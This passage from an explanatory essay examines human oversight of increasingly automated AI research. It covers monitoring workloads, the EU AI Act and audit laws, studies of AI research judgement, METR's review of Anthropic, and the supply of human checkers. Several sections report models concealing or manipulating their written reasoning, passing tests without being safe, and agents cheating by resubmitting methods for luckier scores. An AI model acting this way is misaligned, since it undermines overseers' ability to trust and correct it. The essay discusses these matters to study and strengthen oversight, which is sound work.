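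AI therefore does nearly all the monitoring, and people decide the few cases that reach them. If they are unsure or too busy, the rule requires them to stop the run, so a shortage of checkers should delay research before it weakens safety. But the delays give the company a reason to change the rule. If agents run 10,000 sessions a day and one in 1,000 sets off a false alarm, reviewing the alarms at 30 minutes each takes five hours a day. With 100,000 sessions, it takes 50 hours, and the company has to hire more people, accept more pauses or make the detectors less sensitive. The last option is probably the cheapest and the hardest for outsiders to notice.

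Part of this monitoring relies on models writing down their reasoning honestly. In August, Pachocki said that OpenAI had designed its training to make models less likely to hide their intentions in this reasoning (Fortune, *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, 2026). Three weeks later, he wrote that OpenAI's ability to rely on this method was "progressively diminishing" (Kahn, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, 2026). Advanced models can manipulate the reasoning they write, and some can complete complex tasks without writing any.

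Pachocki expects that confidence in monitoring will increasingly limit AI progress. Oversight would then be the weak link, and companies would be tempted to skip it, as in the earlier cost example. Pachocki hopes companies will instead slow down voluntarily until they share safety standards. But as Kahn points out, Pachocki also argues for training smarter models quickly because people will need them for defence.

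### What the law can keep in place

A legal duty can keep a human checker in the job even when AI alone would be cheaper and just as accurate. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants or score people's credit, so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, override its output and stop it. Article 26 requires organisations that use such a system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

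The EU postponed these duties, which were due to start in August 2026, so nobody can yet say how well they work. They will now apply from December 2, 2027, to systems used in the listed high-risk areas, and from August 2, 2028, to AI built into regulated products such as toys.

A duty like this can easily become a formality. Suppose a lender uses AI to decide 1,000 credit applications a day. It needs about 21 full-time reviewers if a person spends ten minutes on each decision, but only one if a person spends 20 seconds. Article 14 sets no minimum time, and for most uses it doesn't require a person to approve every decision. The main exception is remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd to a watch list, where two people must usually confirm a match before anyone acts on it. The law would keep at least one reviewer at the lender, but competition would push the lender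 towards 20-second reviews.

The Act is meant to prevent this by requiring that overseers be able to stay aware of automation bias. Awareness may not be enough, since even doctors with 20 hours of AI training did much worse when researchers planted errors in the AI's advice. Article 14 also doesn't cover oversight of AI research, which matters most for a takeoff, because AI research is not on the list of high-risk uses and the Act exempts research on models before their release. A European AI company could therefore automate all of its research without breaking Article 14.

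Illinois has gone further with the AI companies themselves. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), the state's SB 315, signed in July 2026, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier AI developers, starting in 2028. Companies will have to pay for the audits whether or not auditing makes them more productive. But an annual audit can't stop a training run that goes wrong between audits. If METR's current trend continues, models' time horizons would also grow about tenfold in that time.

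Auditors also need claims they can test. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that companies don't yet make standardised safety claims that anyone could cleanly confirm or refute. There is also no settled way to measure whether a powerful AI system would try to undermine human control, and a model that does well on existing tests may simply have learned to pass them. An auditor might be able to confirm that a company followed its own procedures without being able to confirm that they work.

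Company support for such laws is uncertain too. Pachocki wants the companies' voluntary safety policies to become mandatory and to be enforced partly by outside auditors. But New York Assemblymember Alex Bores accuses OpenAI of trying to weaken or defeat audit requirements in states including Massachusetts, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026).

### Can AI judge research?

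If AI could check research as well as experts do, there would be less reason to keep people checking it. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests how well AI models judge proposals for AI safety research. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals, and ten safety researchers with between six months and four years of experience scored them from 1 to 5. Four researchers scored each proposal, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. In the final test, the model sees 92 pairs of proposals and has to pick the one a researcher preferred in each pair. The test includes only pairs in which that researcher was strongly confident and had scored the two proposals at least two points apart.

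The best model, Claude Fable 5, picked it 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for other researchers. With only 92 pairs, random guessing would score between 40% and 60% about 95% of the time, so Fable 5 barely beat chance. None of the other models clearly beat chance. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although they were among the best models on general tests of AI agents.

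The gap between 60% and 77% matters more when there are many proposals. Suppose a company compares eight proposals in pairs, keeps the winners and repeats this until one is left. A judge who is right 77% of the time in each round finds the best proposal 46% of the time. A judge who is right 60% of the time finds it 22% of the time, and one who guesses finds it 12.5% of the time.

Some of the models' mistakes look fixable. Baig and colleagues found that swapping the order of two proposals could change a model's stated probability by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much credit to proposals that neatly answered the question they were written for, despite instructions not to focus on this. Fable 5 was right on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. If that figure and the overall 60% come from the same runs, it was right on only about a quarter of the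 other 18 pairs. Hiding the question raised models' accuracy on those 18 by 17 points.

The comparison also makes people look more reliable than they are. Researchers agreed with one another on only 53% of pairs before discussing the proposals and 49% afterwards, so one expert's preference on a typical pair hardly predicted another's. Agreement reached 68% only when a researcher was strongly confident after the discussion, and the test keeps only the clearest of those cases.

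The researchers and the models might both have done better with more time. A LessWrong commenter on the *TASTE* post calculated that the researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, and objected that the models used few tokens and couldn't search the web. Nobody carried out the proposed research, so the test can't show whether the proposals the experts preferred would have worked.

Other tests find weaknesses in models' research judgement. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compared more than 90,000 AI-written proposals with the work of human research communities. Models often found the directions researchers were pursuing, but were worse at turning them into concrete approaches. *SoundnessBench* (2026) found that models are too optimistic about whether a proposal's methods are sound, which is a serious fault in a checker, whose job includes rejecting bad work.

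### AI researchers with a score to aim at

AI does much better when a score shows whether an idea worked. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 ten known faults to reduce in small open models. The faults included deception, sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong) and obeying disguised harmful requests. For each fault, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They proposed training methods, tried each for about 30 minutes on one chip, and shared their results. Three to five tests measured each fault, and the researchers kept one more test hidden to check whether the improvements were real.

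The agents' best methods reduced all ten faults, did better than the untrained models on all the hidden tests, and also worked on larger models. Twenty-eight experienced safety researchers spent up to eight hours each on ideas for seven of the faults. The best AI method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. At about $4 an hour per agent, that time cost roughly $130 for the team, not counting chips, compared with up to $1,200 for one human idea.

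Chen and colleagues don't consider this a fair contest, because the people submitted one idea and never saw how it scored, while the agents could revise their methods. The agents' result for each fault is also the best of about 150 attempts, so it partly reflects luck. On three of the seven faults, no human idea improved the score without damaging the model's other abilities, so the agents had a low baseline to beat. In a separate comparison that is more relevant to oversight, thirty runs in which the agents started from a human idea did no better than thirty in which they chose their own direction.

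AI also did most of the checking. One copy of Claude read the agents' code before each run, another compared it with the agents' written description, and a later review looked for cheating. The reviewers confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 cases, and most of those agents had resubmitted the same method hoping for a luckier score. Since Claude both did the research and checked it, shared blind spots could have hidden other cases. People could have read the descriptions themselves, but it would have taken nearly seven working weeks at ten minutes each.

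The contrast with TASTE fits the distinction Catalini and colleagues draw between measurable and non-measurable work. AI doesn't need good judgement when its results can be scored reliably. If one idea in 50 is excellent, 150 tries have a 95% chance of including at least one, and the scores identify it. Without a score, someone has to choose before seeing any results, and the models in TASTE could barely do that.

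People can make unmeasurable work measurable by building better tests. For example, somebody first had to decide what counts as deception and how to detect it. Chen and colleagues expect people to keep choosing or building the tests while agents search for methods. They also warn that some dangerous faults have no test yet, and that others may appear only after an agent has worked for days, which makes each attempt slow and expensive. Deciding whether a test captures the real danger is more like judging the proposals in TASTE, which even experts often disagreed about. People may keep that part of oversight for a long time without being especially good at it, because nobody can show that AI does it better.

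### Time to check

People can use their authority only if they have time to review the work. OpenAI's agents ran for 24.8 hours per human workday in August. A researcher who checked agent work all day could spend 19 minutes on each hour of it, or five minutes if checking took up a quarter of the day. At Anthropic, where agents ran for six hours per employee hour, the figures are 10 minutes and 2.5 minutes. Much of that runtime needs no review, but the time available to check each hour of it shrinks as companies run more agents.

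*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan et al.) defines the oversight gap as the difference between how much oversight AI research needs and how much it gets. Automation could widen the gap, because agents produce more work, their results may be harder to understand, and companies may employ fewer researchers. It could also narrow the gap, because agents leave detailed logs, companies can monitor them continuously in ways that people wouldn't accept, and researchers who no longer write code have more time to check it. However, companies may use that time to make models more capable instead.

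The paper proposes 14 measures of how far automation has gone and what it does to AI progress and oversight. These five are the ones it recommends to companies for tracking oversight:

| Measure | What it could show | Effort to collect |
|---|---|---|
| Use of AI in high-stakes decisions | Whether people still decide | Low |
| Lists of what AI has permission to do | What agents can do without asking | Low |
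| How researchers spend their time | Whether people have time to check | Low |
| Cases of AI getting around controls | Whether the controls hold | Medium |
| Reviews of past oversight | How many faults got through | High |

A company could do well on the first three measures while its checkers missed most of the faults. Only a review of past oversight would reveal these misses, and it takes the most work. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments collect some of the more sensitive figures in confidence and perhaps publish only industry totals.

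### What outside reviewers can see

METR's reviews of Anthropic are among the most detailed outside checks of an AI company so far. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined Anthropic's claim that in July its models posed a low risk of catastrophe through misalignment, meaning that they pursue aims their developers didn't intend. Their best guess was that the claim was correct, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. This reason for thinking the risk is low will weaken as the models improve.

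The reviewers called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version also led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The review was fairly light and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it removed nothing.

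Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) also includes Claude's review of the risk assessment. An AI reviewer may well spot gaps in an argument that people missed, but Claude's opinion can't settle whether Claude can be trusted.

METR saw much more during its eleven weeks at the company, though Lorica notes that it still lacked unrestricted access to internal systems and unreleased models. METR reports that Anthropic said it made redactions to avoid helping other AI developers. That reason is legitimate, but it means the best evidence about automated research is also what companies most want to keep secret. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) reports that in October the company gave six METR staff access similar to an employee's and gave up its veto over their reports. Anthropic can still require narrow redactions.

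### Who will check later

Oversight also needs a supply of people who know the work well enough to judge it. The 16% relative fall in young workers' employment mentioned earlier comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025), which analysed American payroll records. In the same AI-exposed occupations, employment of more experienced workers held steady or kept growing. The fall was concentrated in jobs where AI tends to automate tasks instead of helping people do them.

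We would expect this if firms were spending less on trainees while keeping the people who can check AI's work. But the records cover jobs, not skills. Other hiring data and Gan's own test also give less reason to blame AI. Young people may also learn to check AI's work by supervising agents, without first doing years of routine work by hand. Nobody has yet followed a group of trainees long enough to find out whether they do.

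In AI research, a shortage could appear much sooner than in the earlier scenario, where training took ten years. The researchers who judged proposals for TASTE had at most four years of experience in AI safety, and those who competed with Anthropic's agents averaged two and a half. If companies stopped hiring juniors, they could run short of researchers with this much experience within a few years. They could also train replacements about as quickly, if enough experienced researchers remained to teach them. Chan and colleagues propose total headcount as one measure, but it would not reveal a shift away from junior staff like the one at Anthropic unless companies also reported how experienced their researchers are.
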